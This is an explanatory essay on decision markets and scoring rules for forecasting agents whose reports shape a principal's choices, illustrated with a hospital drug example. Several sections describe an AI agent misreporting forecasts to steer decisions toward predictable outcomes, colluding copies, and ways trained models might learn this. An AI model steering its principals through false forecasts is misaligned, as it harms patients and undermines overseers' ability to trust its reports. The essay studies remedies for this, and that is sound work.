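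D-separation means that knowing $A$ leaves every path between $F$ and $Y$ blocked, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. In the chain $F \rightarrow A \rightarrow Y$, knowing $A$ blocks the path because, once we know the action, the forecast adds no information about the outcome. By contrast, a collider, which is a variable where two arrows on the path meet, blocks the path until we learn its value or the value of something it causes. For example, rain or a sprinkler could make a lawn wet. Once we know the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain more likely.

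D-separation fails if the forecast affects the outcome directly, for example because a patient hears a gloomy forecast and stops eating. It also fails if the principal has private information. The doctors see how severe each case is, so severity $S$ affects treatment $A$ as well as recovery $Y$. This creates the path $F \rightarrow A \leftarrow S \rightarrow Y$, in which treatment is a collider, and knowing that a patient got the drug opens the path. If the doctors gave the drug despite a discouraging forecast, the patient is probably a severe case.

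Suppose the agent reports recovery probabilities of 0.26 with the drug and 0.41 without it, and the doctors respond by giving the drug only to severe patients. Then 20% of treated patients and 45% of untreated ones recover, so the report is wrong. If the agent had reported 0.20 and 0.45 and the doctors had responded the same way, the report would have been right. If it had reported 0.50 and 0.25 and the doctors had treated everyone, its forecast for treatment would also have been right. The recovery rate among treated patients depends on what the agent reports, so telling the agent to be accurate doesn't determine which numbers it should report.

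Forecast-invariance doesn't by itself make a forecast causal. If the doctors ignore the agent, its report can't change anything, so the target is forecast-invariant, but the correct forecast for treated patients is still 0.26. Boeken and colleagues separately assume that nothing confounds the action and the outcome, which lets them treat the conditional forecast as a forecast of $P(Y \mid do(A))$. When the report influences the action, d-separation also guarantees that the two quantities are equal, because any confounder would open a path through the collider. An agent whose report influences the action can therefore answer the causal question with a conditional forecast if the report affects the outcome only through the action and the principal doesn't decide using private information that bears on the outcome.

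The theorem also holds when the forecast is conditional on other observed facts. If the doctors tell the agent how severe a case is, it can forecast recovery with and without the drug for patients of that severity. These conditional forecasts are also causal, but only if the doctors tell the agent everything that affects both their decision and the patient's chances, including hunches they might find hard to put into words.

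### Closing the gap in a market

One of Hanson's remedies is to let people with inside information trade. If doctors bet on a patient they have examined, the price comes to reflect severity, much as if the forecast were conditional on it. Another is to announce when the decision will be made and use the prices just before then. *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* explains that the bias arises only when new information arrives after the market sets a price and before someone decides. If the decision follows directly from the latest prices, no new information can come between them.

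In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't help. Suppose traders bet on two coins landing heads. The coin with the higher price will be flipped, and bets on the other will be refunded. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. A trader who expects others to find out which kind B is should pay more for B. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, it will be flipped, and she will win her bet. If it always lands tails, its price will fall, it won't be flipped, and she will get her money back.

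Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and had the truth about coin B revealed 24 hours before the close. Traders at first bid B well above A, as Dynomight had predicted, but by the close the prices reflected the coins' real chances. The experiment supports both sides, since the early prices were misleading but the decision depended on the closing prices.

Dynomight then described a market that could go wrong right up to the close. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that it closes immediately and an equal chance that the organizers reveal whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. A bet on B is void only if the revelation comes first and B always lands tails, which has probability $0.5 \times 0.41 = 0.205$. The bet is therefore worth $0.59/0.795$, or about 74 cents. Half the time the market closes before the revelation, and the organizers flip the worse coin. This lowers the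 chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but by the same arithmetic B would have a higher price than A even if its chance of being the always-heads coin were only 43%. Hanson agrees that these prices are biased. He suggests holding a new market just before each possible closing time, with "wait" as a third option.

Dynomight also offers a proof that changing the payouts can't solve the problem, as long as bets are void whenever the price ends too low. Two traders may agree about what will happen if the price ends high enough but disagree about what the action would have done if the price had ended too low. They expect the same payouts, so they bid the same amount, even though they disagree about the action's average effect. One reader replied that the market only has to rank the best action first, which is a weaker requirement than revealing everyone's full beliefs. So this proof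 doesn't show that the market will choose badly.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that a market can create its own confounder even when it makes the decision. Suppose someone proposes a half-billion-dollar bronze bull for Times Square, which would slightly reduce national welfare. If traders believe a market would approve such a project only when the economy is strong, they will expect higher welfare given approval than given rejection, and the market will approve it. Hanson's timing remedy answers part of this argument. When the decision depends only on closing prices that everyone can see, traders learn nothing new about the economy from approval, so the price for the approved option should reflect its real effect. But bets on the rejected option are void, so traders can keep believing that markets reject such projects only in bad times without losing money.

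There is little evidence from real markets. The same essay cites a study by Cowgill and Zitzewitz of Ford's internal markets, where traders bet on whether customers would like a new car feature if Ford tested it. Features with low or middling prices did worse than their prices implied, possibly because traders reasoned that Ford would test only promising features. However, Ford later said it had never shown customers some of the features, so some of the apparent failures may not have been real.

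### Randomizing some decisions

A more reliable remedy is to decide some cases at random, so that severity doesn't affect treatment in those cases. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, the bets are void and the principal decides however it likes. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin flip decides. Contracts on the hospital's drug would then sell for 50 and 25 cents, and the hospital could use those prices to decide the other 95% of cases.

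This works because the bets stand only in the random cases. If bets stood in every case and a coin decided only 5% of them, severe patients would make up 88% of the treated group instead of 90%, and the prices would move only to about 27 cents for treatment and 40 cents for no treatment. The contract for treatment would sell for more than the one for no treatment only if the coin decided more than 37.5% of cases. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* makes this objection in general terms.

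In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson proposes a less demanding version, in which about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead are rejected at random. A reader asked whether the bets would then have to be conditional on the random rejection. In the hospital's case they would, because denying the drug at random to 5% of the patients doctors wanted to treat would lower the recovery rate among all untreated patients only from 41% to about 39%. Among the patients denied it at random, 9% would recover, compared with 26% of those who got it. This comparison is causal, but it covers only the patients doctors choose to treat, who are mostly severe cases. To find out what would happen if everyone got the drug, the hospital would also have to give it at random to some patients doctors wouldn't have treated.

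Some decisions are too important to randomize. For elections, Hanson has suggested bets that stand only if the vote is nearly tied, because the winner is then close to random. Dynomight points out that a near tie could itself have effects, such as riots over the result.

### What "if we treat" means

The hospital might ask, "How many patients will recover if we treat them?" The answer is 26% if this means the patients doctors will end up treating, and 50% if it means all patients, supposing doctors gave everyone the drug. An honest agent could give either answer. If doctors watch treated patients more closely, it is also unclear whether to count the benefit of that extra attention as part of the treatment's effect.

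A dispute between Dynomight and a reader arises from this kind of ambiguity. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, partly because they tend to be richer and thinner. Dynomight argues that traders betting on whether a random person dies, conditional on high vitamin D, would account for this difference even if they thought the vitamin useless. The reader objects that such traders would bet that a policy of raising vitamin D consumption would not lengthen lives. Both can be right, because the first bet is about people who already have high levels and the second is about the effect of a policy that raises them. Even the second bet may be confounded, since a government that adopts such a policy may also improve health in other ways.

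A more careful question would be: "Suppose a coin decides which of the next 1,000 patients get the drug, and doctors change nothing else. What share of the treated patients will recover?" For a trained model, though, the wording matters less than how the answers are scored. If developers ask this question in training but score the answers against ordinary records, training will favor 0.26, and the model may learn to give observational answers to causal questions.

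### When the agent forecasts its own action

Philosophers disagree about which reading to use when an agent forecasts the results of its own decision. Hanson relates decision selection bias to Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box, or take both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. The chance of finding the million is then 0.99 given that the agent takes one box and 0.01 given that it takes both. But the choice can't change what is in the closed box, so whatever the box contains, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both.

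Price (2011) describes such problems as an apparent tension between choosing by causes and choosing by evidence alone. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best expected effects, and evidential decision theory recommends the one that would be the best news. Suppose someone asks the agent how likely the million is if it takes one box. It can honestly answer 0.99 if the question is evidential, but if the question is causal, it should give its probability that the million is already there. Hanson, replying to Dynomight, says only that the trades and the decision should use the same kind of probability, and takes no position on which kind decisions need. The hospital wants to know what the drug does, so on this view it should use causal forecasts for both.

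An agent in a hospital is unlikely to meet such a predictor, but it may run into a milder form of the problem. Suppose it makes the treatment decisions and follows the doctors' old habits. Before it sees a patient, it expects 26% of those it treats to recover, because most of them will be severe cases. Once it knows that a patient has a mild case, its decision to treat reveals nothing more about the patient, and both readings give an 80% chance of recovery.

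The gap between $P(Y \mid T=1)$ and $P(Y \mid do(T=1))$ can return if the agent doesn't know what is driving its choice. A neural network might favor the drug because of subtle signs of severity in a patient's notes, without being able to report them. Its leaning toward treatment would then be evidence that the patient will do badly. And if an agent is certain that it won't treat, it gives $T=1$ probability zero, so the usual formula for $P(Y \mid T=1)$ is undefined. Its causal model can still give a value for $P(Y \mid do(T=1))$, but if the agent is right that it won't treat, no outcome will test that value.

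## Can an agent be rewarded into honesty when its answer decides the action?

Suppose the doctors stop acting on private information about severity, so that a correct conditional forecast also answers the causal question. The agent correctly believes that 50% of patients would recover with the drug and 25% without it. It reports a probability of recovery for each option, the hospital picks the option with the higher probability, and the agent earns the log score of its forecast for that option. The hospital can't score the other forecast because nobody sees what would have happened under the other option.

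If the agent is honest, the hospital treats, and the agent expects a score of −0.69. If it reports 0.20 for treatment and 0.25 for no treatment, the hospital withholds the drug, and the agent expects −0.56. So the agent gains by steering the decision, and the hospital loses one recovery for every four patients. The hospital would also find the false report hard to notice, because it never tests the 0.20, and the 0.25 it does test is correct.

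The probabilities come from an example in Othman and Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), which also proves that the problem doesn't depend on the log score. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) states their result for symmetric scoring rules, which stay the same when the outcomes' labels are swapped. If the principal always takes the action whose forecast it likes best, no symmetric rule can guarantee both that the principal takes the truly best action and that the agent has a strict incentive to be honest about that action.

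With two outcomes, every symmetric, strictly proper rule, like the Brier score, gives an honest agent its lowest expected score when the true probability is 0.5. The agent would therefore rather forecast an option with any other success rate than a treatment that works half the time. Steering does harm only when the better option is the less predictable one. If 90% of patients recovered with the drug and 70% without it, the agent and the hospital would both prefer treatment.

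### Lies about the action the principal takes

In this example the agent lies only about the option the hospital rejects. Boeken and colleagues prove a broader impossibility theorem, which also covers lies about the chosen option. Suppose the hospital withholds the drug only if the agent says that at least 30% of patients would recover without it. An honest agent reports 0.25, the hospital treats, and the agent expects a Brier score of −0.25. If it reports 0.30 instead, the hospital withholds the drug and the agent expects −0.19, because the error of 0.05 lowers its expected score by only 0.0025. The agent's best report is therefore a false forecast of an outcome the hospital will observe.

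The theorem applies to any ordinary scoring rule, including the Brier and log scores, under which a slightly wrong forecast of an easily predicted outcome can beat a perfect forecast of a less predictable one. For every such rule, there is some way of responding to reports that makes a false forecast of the observed outcome score higher than an honest one, even if the report affects the outcome only through the action. Adding some randomness to the response is not enough to prevent this. If the hospital followed its 30% rule nine times out of ten and did the opposite otherwise, an honest report would score about −0.244 and the false report about −0.196.

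Markets give traders a different reason to steer the decision, because a trader earns the amount by which she improves on the previous forecast. In an example from *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), a company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever the market thinks is more likely to make a profit. The market currently gives solar a chance of 2/3 and wind 2/5. The last trader thinks solar's chance is only 1/3 and agrees about wind. If she says so, the company picks wind and she earns nothing, since she hasn't changed the forecast for wind. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, which she considers the worse option, and she expects to earn 2/9 under a quadratic score for correcting the solar forecast.

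### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast can also affect its outcome when nobody uses it to choose an action. Researchers call the general phenomenon performative prediction. Suppose patients hear the agent's forecast $f$ of their chance of recovery, and a low forecast discourages them, so that their actual chance is $0.2 + 0.5f$. The only accurate forecast is $f = 0.4$, which has an expected Brier score of −0.24. But if the agent reports 0, the recovery rate falls to 20%, which makes outcomes easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.20. The agent therefore scores best by reporting that nobody will recover, even though a fifth of the patients will.

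A forecast is a fixed point if it is still accurate after it has influenced the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence outcomes, the report with the highest expected score is almost never a fixed point. If there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, a scoring rule can bring the highest-scoring report as close to a fixed point as desired. The stakes then vary enormously, and an expert might earn millions for an accurate forecast near 2/3 but a few cents for one near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no rule can do this. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the straight-line distance between the highest-scoring report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

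Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an auditor who fines the agent for misreporting and is more likely to catch larger misreports. In the example above, an expected fine of $\frac{1}{2}(f-0.4)^2$ moves the best report from 0 to 0.30, and a fine ten times as large moves it to 0.39. No finite fine moves it all the way to 0.4 as long as the agent also earns the Brier score. Chan therefore proposes replacing the score with a flat fee, so that the fine is the only part of its payoff the agent can affect. The auditor must know enough about the right answer to recognize a wrong one, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a fine on an algorithm.

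### How a trained model might come to steer

A model trained to forecast won't necessarily steer. Most training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in whatever direction would improve its score. If developers score the model on past patients, its answers can't have changed what happened to them, so training doesn't reward steering. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, procedures that treat the outcome probabilities as constant while improving the forecast lead to fixed points. Which fixed point they reach depends on factors such as where training started, not on which one is easiest to predict.

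Hudson describes four ways steering could still arise. A model might search through possible reports for the one with the highest expected score, because developers built it to or because it learned to. Developers or competing firms might keep using the models that score best and discard the others. A model trained only on past cases might generalize badly when it knows that its forecasts can change the outcome. And developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradient descent.

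Hudson argues for these possibilities but doesn't test any of them. The second seems to require the least of the model. If a hospital tried ten agents for a year and kept the one with the best scores, it would tend to keep one whose reports had led doctors toward treatments with predictable outcomes, even if that agent didn't know it was being scored. The first and third require a model that chooses its reports for their effects, and nobody can tell whether a model does this from its accuracy on old records.

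### Choosing at random and weighting the scores

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give a repair that works with any strictly proper score $s$. The hospital uses the forecasts to set a probability $d_a$ for each option $a$, never zero, and draws its decision at random. It then pays the agent

$$\frac{s(f_a, y)}{d_a},$$

where $a$ is the option drawn, $f_a$ the agent's forecast for it and $y$ the outcome. Write $\bar s(f,p)$ for the expected score of a forecast $f$ when the agent believes $p$, with 1 for treatment and 0 for no treatment. The agent's expected reward is

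$$d_1 \frac{\bar s(f_1,p_1)}{d_1} + d_0 \frac{\bar s(f_0,p_0)}{d_0} = \bar s(f_1,p_1) + \bar s(f_0,p_0).$$

The probabilities cancel, so the agent expects the same reward as if the hospital could score both forecasts, and it gains nothing by influencing the hospital's decision.

For instance, let the hospital follow the higher forecast 90% of the time and use the Brier score. Without weighting, honesty earns −0.244, and reporting 0.20 for treatment earns −0.203. With weighting, honesty earns −0.4375 and the false report −0.5275. The difference of 0.09 is the ordinary penalty for being wrong by 0.30. (If doctors still took severity into account, the hospital would have to divide each patient's score by the probability of that decision for a patient of that severity. Dividing by the overall share of patients treated would leave 0.26 as the best report.)

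The principal has to randomize if it wants a strict incentive for honesty about every option. Suppose two agents disagree only about an option the hospital would never choose. They expect the same reward from any given report, so no payment can make each strictly prefer its own honest report. Chen and colleagues prove this for every decision rule that leaves out an action.

To keep the guarantee, the principal must sometimes take an action it thinks is worse, and the less likely it is to take that action, the more it must pay when it does. If an option has a one-in-a-thousand probability, the score is multiplied by a thousand when that option is chosen. Chen and colleagues work out the best compromise for a principal with a fixed budget. If the largest unweighted payment for either option is $1 and the hospital can afford $50, it must give each option a probability of at least 2%, so it can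 choose its favorite at most 98% of the time.

Chen and colleagues themselves doubt that principals would keep such a promise. In their example, a manager choosing between two software developers would have to be willing to hire the slower one. A hospital would have to withhold a drug it believes works from one patient in fifty. Hudson adds that in machine learning, very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data, because the rare actions are what keep the agent honest. The principal also has to know the probabilities. Boeken and colleagues point out that if it can only estimate them, it needs an unbiased estimate of the weights, and it is unclear whether one exists. The guarantee also holds for only one report at a time, so an agent that reports repeatedly may still gain by misleading others early on.

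### Paying the agent for results

The agent steers the decision because the hospital rewards it for accuracy but wants patients to recover. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies what happens when the principal instead rewards the agent for the outcome the principal wants. There, the agent recommends an action and forecasts its outcome, and the principal follows the recommendation.

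The simplest scheme is to give the agent a fixed share of the principal's gains, say $1 per recovery. The agent then recommends treatment, but it has no reason to report 0.50 rather than 0.90. To get an honest number as well, the principal can sell shares at rising prices. In one version, an agent that reports $f$ receives $f$ shares, each worth $1 if the patient recovers, for a total price of $f^2/2$. Its expected profit is

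$$fp - \tfrac{1}{2}f^2,$$

which is highest at $f = p$, where it equals $p^2/2$. The agent expects 12.5 cents if it recommends treatment and reports 0.50, and about 3 cents if it recommends no treatment and reports 0.25. It does best by being honest about both the recommendation and the number.

This doesn't contradict Othman and Sandholm's theorem, because the payment is not symmetric. It treats recovery as better than non-recovery, so the principal has to say how good each outcome is. That is easy if only recovery counts, but a hospital that also cares about pain, disability and cost must put a value on each combination. Hudson regards the difficulty of doing this as a central reason for wanting symmetric rules. Hudson also notes that the approach can fail if an outcome changes what the principal wants or its ability to report the outcome honestly. For example, an agent paid per recorded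 recovery might favor a treatment that makes patients say they feel well even if they haven't recovered.

The principal also learns less than it would from a full forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a payment that always makes the best recommendation optimal can give the agent a strict incentive to reveal the expected utility of the recommended action, but no other feature of its outcomes. If the hospital values a partial recovery at half a full one, a drug that partly cures everyone and a drug that fully cures half the patients are both worth 0.50, and the agent has no strict incentive to say which kind it is recommending. Any reward for getting such details right would pull the agent toward predictable actions. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, the best action leads to one of $m$ equally likely outcomes and another action leads to a bad outcome for certain. An honest forecast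 earns a quadratic score of $1/m$ for the first action and 1 for the second, so the agent recommends the second.

Boeken and colleagues get around this limit with one more assumption. If the principal knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than some amount $\Delta$, it can pay

$$U(a,y) + \Delta \, s(f_a,y),$$

where both the utility $U$ and the strictly proper score $s$ lie between 0 and 1. The accuracy bonus is then too small to make a worse action attractive. In the hospital, where the gap is 0.25, take $\Delta = 0.2$ and let the score be 1 minus the squared error. Honesty earns $0.50 + 0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.65$, and steering toward no treatment earns about 0.41. Oesterheld and Conitzer require their payments to work however close two actions may be, which is why their theorem doesn't rule this out. But a principal usually asks for advice because it doesn't know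 how far apart the actions are. If all it knows is that the gap exceeds one percentage point, the guaranteed bonus for accuracy is worth at most a hundredth of a recovery.

The scheme still works when the principal has some kinds of private information. The agent makes a separate recommendation for each thing the principal might observe, such as "treat if the case is severe", and the principal follows whichever applies. Oesterheld and Conitzer also extend the scheme to several experts, who should not be able to sell shares short, because short selling would let them profit when the principal's project goes badly.

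### Scoring only the agent's error

The expected Brier score is the sum of the squared error, $(f-p)^2$, and the unpredictability of the outcome, $p(1-p)$. Only the unpredictability gives the agent a reason to steer the outcome, so Boeken and colleagues propose penalizing the agent for the squared error alone. The squared error is an example of a divergence, a measure of how far a forecast is from the true distribution.

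The hospital doesn't know $p$, but it can estimate the squared error from a group of patients who received the same option. If $n$ patients receive it and a share $\hat p$ of them recover, the estimate is

$$(\hat p - f)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

The subtraction corrects for chance, since $\hat p$ will usually differ a little from $p$ even if the forecast is perfect. With 100 treated patients, 52 recoveries and a forecast of 0.50, the estimate is about −0.002. Individual estimates can be negative, but their average equals the true squared error for any group of at least two patients. So an honest agent expects a charge of zero whichever option the hospital picks. An agent that reports 0.30 for untreated patients to pass the 30% threshold expects a charge of 0.0025, so it no longer gains from that lie.

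The hospital needn't know the probability of each decision, and the method works even when the forecast directly affects the outcome, as long as some correct forecast exists. But the method only removes the reward for steering, which leaves the agent indifferent between helping and misleading the hospital. An agent that reports 0.20 for treatment and 0.25 for no treatment also expects a charge of zero, since the hospital never tests the 0.20. A small extra payment per recovery would make the agent prefer to help, but the hospital would again have to say which outcomes it prefers.

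### Making agents compete

Hudson keeps the symmetric score and adds a second agent. Each agent earns its own score minus the average score of the others:

$$S_i = s(f_{i,a}, y) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(f_{j,a}, y).$$

The agents' rewards always add up to zero. If the hospital moves to a more predictable option, every agent's forecast becomes easier, and the gains cancel out. For each option, the hospital believes the agent with the most favorable forecast, then chooses the option that looks best.

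Suppose one agent reports 0.50 for treatment and the other reports 0.20 to steer the hospital away from treating. The hospital believes the 0.50 and treats, and under the Brier score the second agent loses 0.09 on average. If both report 0.20, the hospital withholds the drug and both score zero, but either agent could then switch to 0.50, get the hospital to treat, and win 0.09 from the other. Exaggerating the prospects without treatment also fails, because an agent that reports 0.60 for no treatment gets the hospital to withhold the drug but loses about 0.12 to an honest rival.

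Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own report, the principal takes the best action and all agents are honest about it. He also proves that any symmetric rule with this guarantee must be zero-sum, and concludes that such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident. As before, honesty about the rejected actions is only weakly best. The principal can make it strictly best for some of them by choosing partly at random, and can limit the random choice to actions it would be willing to take if it knew the truth. This is a large improvement on the weighting scheme, which requires some chance of taking even a disastrous action.

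The proofs assume that all the agents know the true probabilities. Without this assumption, an agent can again gain by steering the decision. Suppose 35% of patients recover with a drug and 30% recover without it. One agent knows both figures, while its rival wrongly thinks that nobody recovers without the drug. If the first agent reports 0.36 for no treatment, the hospital withholds the drug. The agent's expected penalty is 0.0036 and its rival's is 0.09, so it gains about 0.086. It would have gained nothing by reporting honestly. Like the trader in solar and wind, it steers the decision toward the question it knows more about than its rival does. Hudson names differences in information as the main theoretical gap.

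The agents could also collude. If both report 0.20 for treatment, neither loses anything, because their rewards still add up to zero. Hudson's theorems rule this out because one agent would change its report to get a higher score. Some of the theorems also cover groups that change their reports together, but only to raise their own scores. Two copies of the same model that both preferred that patients go untreated for some other reason could pass up those higher scores.

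Hudson tested the scheme in a small artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the context. A randomly initialized neural network supplied the true probabilities. A simulated principal with random preferences chose actions at random, with more weight on those that looked better under the forecasts. Hudson trained models on the log score, using updates that accounted for how each forecast changed the principal's choice. This training builds in a reward for steering, so the experiment can't show whether any of the four routes would occur.

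Without competition, the models became the most accurate of all on the action the principal took. Their accuracy across all eight actions first rose and then fell sharply, and the principal's utility stopped improving when it fell. Hudson implemented competition in two ways. One set each model against a frozen copy of itself. The other drew two different forecasts from the same model by randomly switching off parts of the network. In both versions, accuracy and the principal's utility kept rising.

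A second experiment began with models that had already learned to steer. Training against an exact copy worked about as well as removing the reward for steering, which makes sense because the two methods produce nearly the same adjustments. Competition between two different forecasts reduced steering faster and further. Hudson suspects this is because the principal tried a wider range of actions. The results also held under the Brier score, with more than two forecasts, and when the principal averaged the forecasts. However, the competitors were always versions of one model, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents with really different information.

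### Agents with a stake in the decision

So far the agent has cared only about its reward. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers an expert who also cares what the principal decides. For example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The hall's owner pays the weather forecaster a kickback if she rents it. The mayor's decision doesn't affect the weather, so the kickback is the forecaster's only reason to lie.

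To put numbers on this, let the mayor rent the hall if the forecast is 0.4 or more, and let the kickback be worth 0.1 on the scale of the Brier score. A forecaster who believes 0.3 expects −0.21 if he is honest. If he reports 0.4, he loses 0.01 in accuracy, gains the kickback and ends up with −0.12. Boutilier's remedy is to subtract the expert's private benefit from his score:

$$C(f,y) = s(f,y) - b(d,y),$$

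where $b(d,y)$ is what the expert gains from decision $d$ when the outcome is $y$. The mayor deducts 0.1 whenever she rents the hall, and the false report falls to −0.22. Boutilier proves that every payment that makes honesty optimal for such an expert has this form, with $s$ a proper score.

An expert who would lose by taking part may refuse to forecast. To ensure that he takes part, whatever he expects the mayor to do without him, she has to leave him at least as well off as his favorite decision would. The cheapest way is to match the bribe, paying him 0.1 when she chooses the park and nothing when she rents the hall. He then has no incentive either to lie or to be accurate. Boutilier advises principals to use experts whose stake is small or whose interests match their own, unless they can compel a forecast.

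The mayor may not know the exact size of the kickback. If she knows each of the expert's benefits to within $\delta$, he can gain at most $2\delta$ by lying, or $\delta$ if she consistently uses, say, the lowest possible figure. Under the Brier score, moving his forecast $x$ away from his true belief lowers his expected score by $x^2$, so with $\delta = 0.02$ and consistent estimates he won't move it by more than about 0.14. He can therefore change her decision only when his true belief is near her threshold, where the wrong choice is only slightly worse for her.

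In principle, the hospital could combine this deduction with weighted scores. If it subtracted exactly what the agent gains from each decision, leaving only the weighted score as its total reward, honesty would again be the agent's best strategy. But someone must know that gain, or at least a limit on it. The mayor might find out what the owner of the hall is paying, but the developers of a trained model may have no way to tell whether it has come to prefer one treatment, or how strongly.

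## What does the agent learn from the experiments its answers lead to?

Suppose the hospital sets the payments so that the agent always reports what it believes. If the agent wrongly believes that only 20% of patients would recover with the drug, it will honestly report 0.20 with the drug and 0.25 without it. The agent that was steering the hospital away from treatment reported the same numbers. The hospital withholds the drug and so never tests the 0.20, and the agent can go on believing and reporting it for years.

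Other false beliefs lead to experiments that correct them. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.3 to the confounded graph and 0.7 to the one in which the drug makes patients severe. It expects 33% of patients to recover with the drug and 36% without it, so the hospital again stops giving the drug. But only 25% of the untreated patients recover. If 5 of the first 20 do, the agent raises its probability for the confounded graph to 0.57 and recommends the drug.

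### Acting and learning

Halpern and colleagues model how an agent's causal beliefs guide its actions and how the results change those beliefs. The true causal model stays fixed, while chance circumstances, such as how ill each patient is, vary from one period to the next. In each period the agent chooses an intervention and the variables it will observe afterwards. For example, it might give a drug and see whether the patient recovers, but not how severe the case was. The agent then multiplies its probability for each causal model by the probability of the observation under that model, and rescales the results so they add up to one.

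The agent may also see something that is impossible under every model it considers. Halpern and colleagues give it a backup belief for such cases, which doesn't affect its choices until one occurs.

The value of an action $a$ to an agent with beliefs $\mu$ is its expected payoff now plus what the agent can expect to gain later:

$$V(a,\mu) = E\left[u(a) + \delta \max_{a'} V(a',\mu')\right].$$

Here $u(a)$ is the immediate payoff, $\mu'$ is the agent's belief after it sees the result, and $\delta$, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values future payoffs. An action with a low immediate payoff can be the best choice if its result would improve later decisions.

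Suppose the agent knows that 25% of patients recover without the drug. It gives a 30% chance that the drug raises this to 50% and a 70% chance that it lowers it to 10%. It therefore expects 22% to recover with the drug, so treating everyone for a month would mean 0.03 fewer recoveries per patient on average. But if that month settles the question, there is a 30% chance of gaining 0.25 recoveries per patient in every later month, which is worth $0.075\,\delta/(1-\delta)$ today. This gain exceeds the first month's loss if $\delta$ is above about 0.29, so only a very impatient agent would refuse the trial. An agent certain that the drug doesn't work would also refuse it, however patient it is.

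In a steady state, the agent takes an action that has the highest value given its beliefs, and the results never change those beliefs. Halpern and colleagues prove that the agent always reaches a steady state if chance plays no part and the true model is one it could come to believe. Each observation either leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged or permanently rules out at least one of finitely many models, so learning must eventually stop. But it may stop before the agent finds the true model.

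### The ritual, the bounty and the two drugs

Halpern and colleagues illustrate this with a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day, convinced that the sun wouldn't rise without it. They value a day with the ritual and a sunrise at 9, and a day with neither at 0. Skipping the ritual once would show them their mistake, but they are certain of their model, so they expect to learn nothing by skipping it and to lose a day's sunlight. So they perform the ritual every morning, the sun rises, and their belief doesn't change.

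In another example, a colonial governor in India is deciding whether to pay a bounty for dead cobras. He thinks a bounty will make people hunt snakes but doesn't realize it will also make people breed them. The snake population starts at level 1. Hunting lowers it by 1 and breeding raises it by 2. The governor loses 2 points for each level of the population and 1 point for paying the bounty. He expects −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, so he offers it. The population rises to level 2, and he gets −5. This was impossible under his model, so he adopts his backup belief, which here is the true model, and withdraws the bounty.

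The governor is as certain of a false model as the tribe is, and no more interested in experimenting. He learns because he took the action he overrated, while the tribe never takes the action it underrates. Similarly, a hospital that follows its agent's advice will soon discover if a recommended drug is useless, but may never discover that a rejected one works.

Halpern and colleagues also consider agents who suspect that their models are incomplete. Such an agent assigns each action a probability of producing something it can't foresee, and puts a value on that discovery. Suppose the tribe has $\delta = 0.9$, so performing the ritual forever is worth 90. They think skipping it once has a 10% chance of surprising them, and they plan to resume it for good if it doesn't. They will then skip it only if they value the surprise at more than 171. Such curiosity matters most when the familiar options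 are poor, but the tribe is satisfied with the ritual.

When chance does play a part, the agent may never settle on one action. In a medical version of another of their examples, an agent thinks one of two drugs cures 75% of patients and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. In fact both cure 50%. While the agent favors drug A, each cure multiplies the odds that A is the better drug by 1.5, and each failure multiplies them by 0.5. Cures and failures are equally common, and one of each multiplies the odds by 0.75, so the agent eventually comes to favor B. The same thing then happens with B, and the agent goes on switching forever. If it always recommends the drug it thinks is better, its honest forecast of that drug's cure rate is never below 62.5%. More data can't correct this, because the agent never considers that the drugs might be equally good.

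Economists have studied similar traps in games. In a self-confirming equilibrium, which Fudenberg and Levine described in 1993, each player does the best they can given their beliefs. Those beliefs are right about everything the players see, but may be wrong about what others would do in situations that never arise. The ritual is a one-player example. Esponda and Pouzo's Berk–Nash equilibrium (2016) also covers players whose models are all wrong. Each player acts on whichever of their models best fits the results of their own play, as measured by expected log score. In the two-drug example, giving each drug half the time is such an equilibrium, because both of the agent's models then fit equally badly and it has no reason to prefer either drug. Halpern and colleagues add an explicit account of causal beliefs, and of what an agent does when the evidence is impossible under all its models.

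### Mistaking one's own action for evidence

Halpern and colleagues assume that the agent treats its own actions as interventions. A sequence model, which learns to predict the next item in a sequence, may not do so. Developers can train one on records of what experts did and saw, then have it take the action it predicts an expert would take next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how this can go wrong.

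In an example from Ortega and colleagues, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model then has to choose without being told where the prize is. It picks a box at random, adds this choice to the records, and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the probability is still one half. They call this error a self-delusion.

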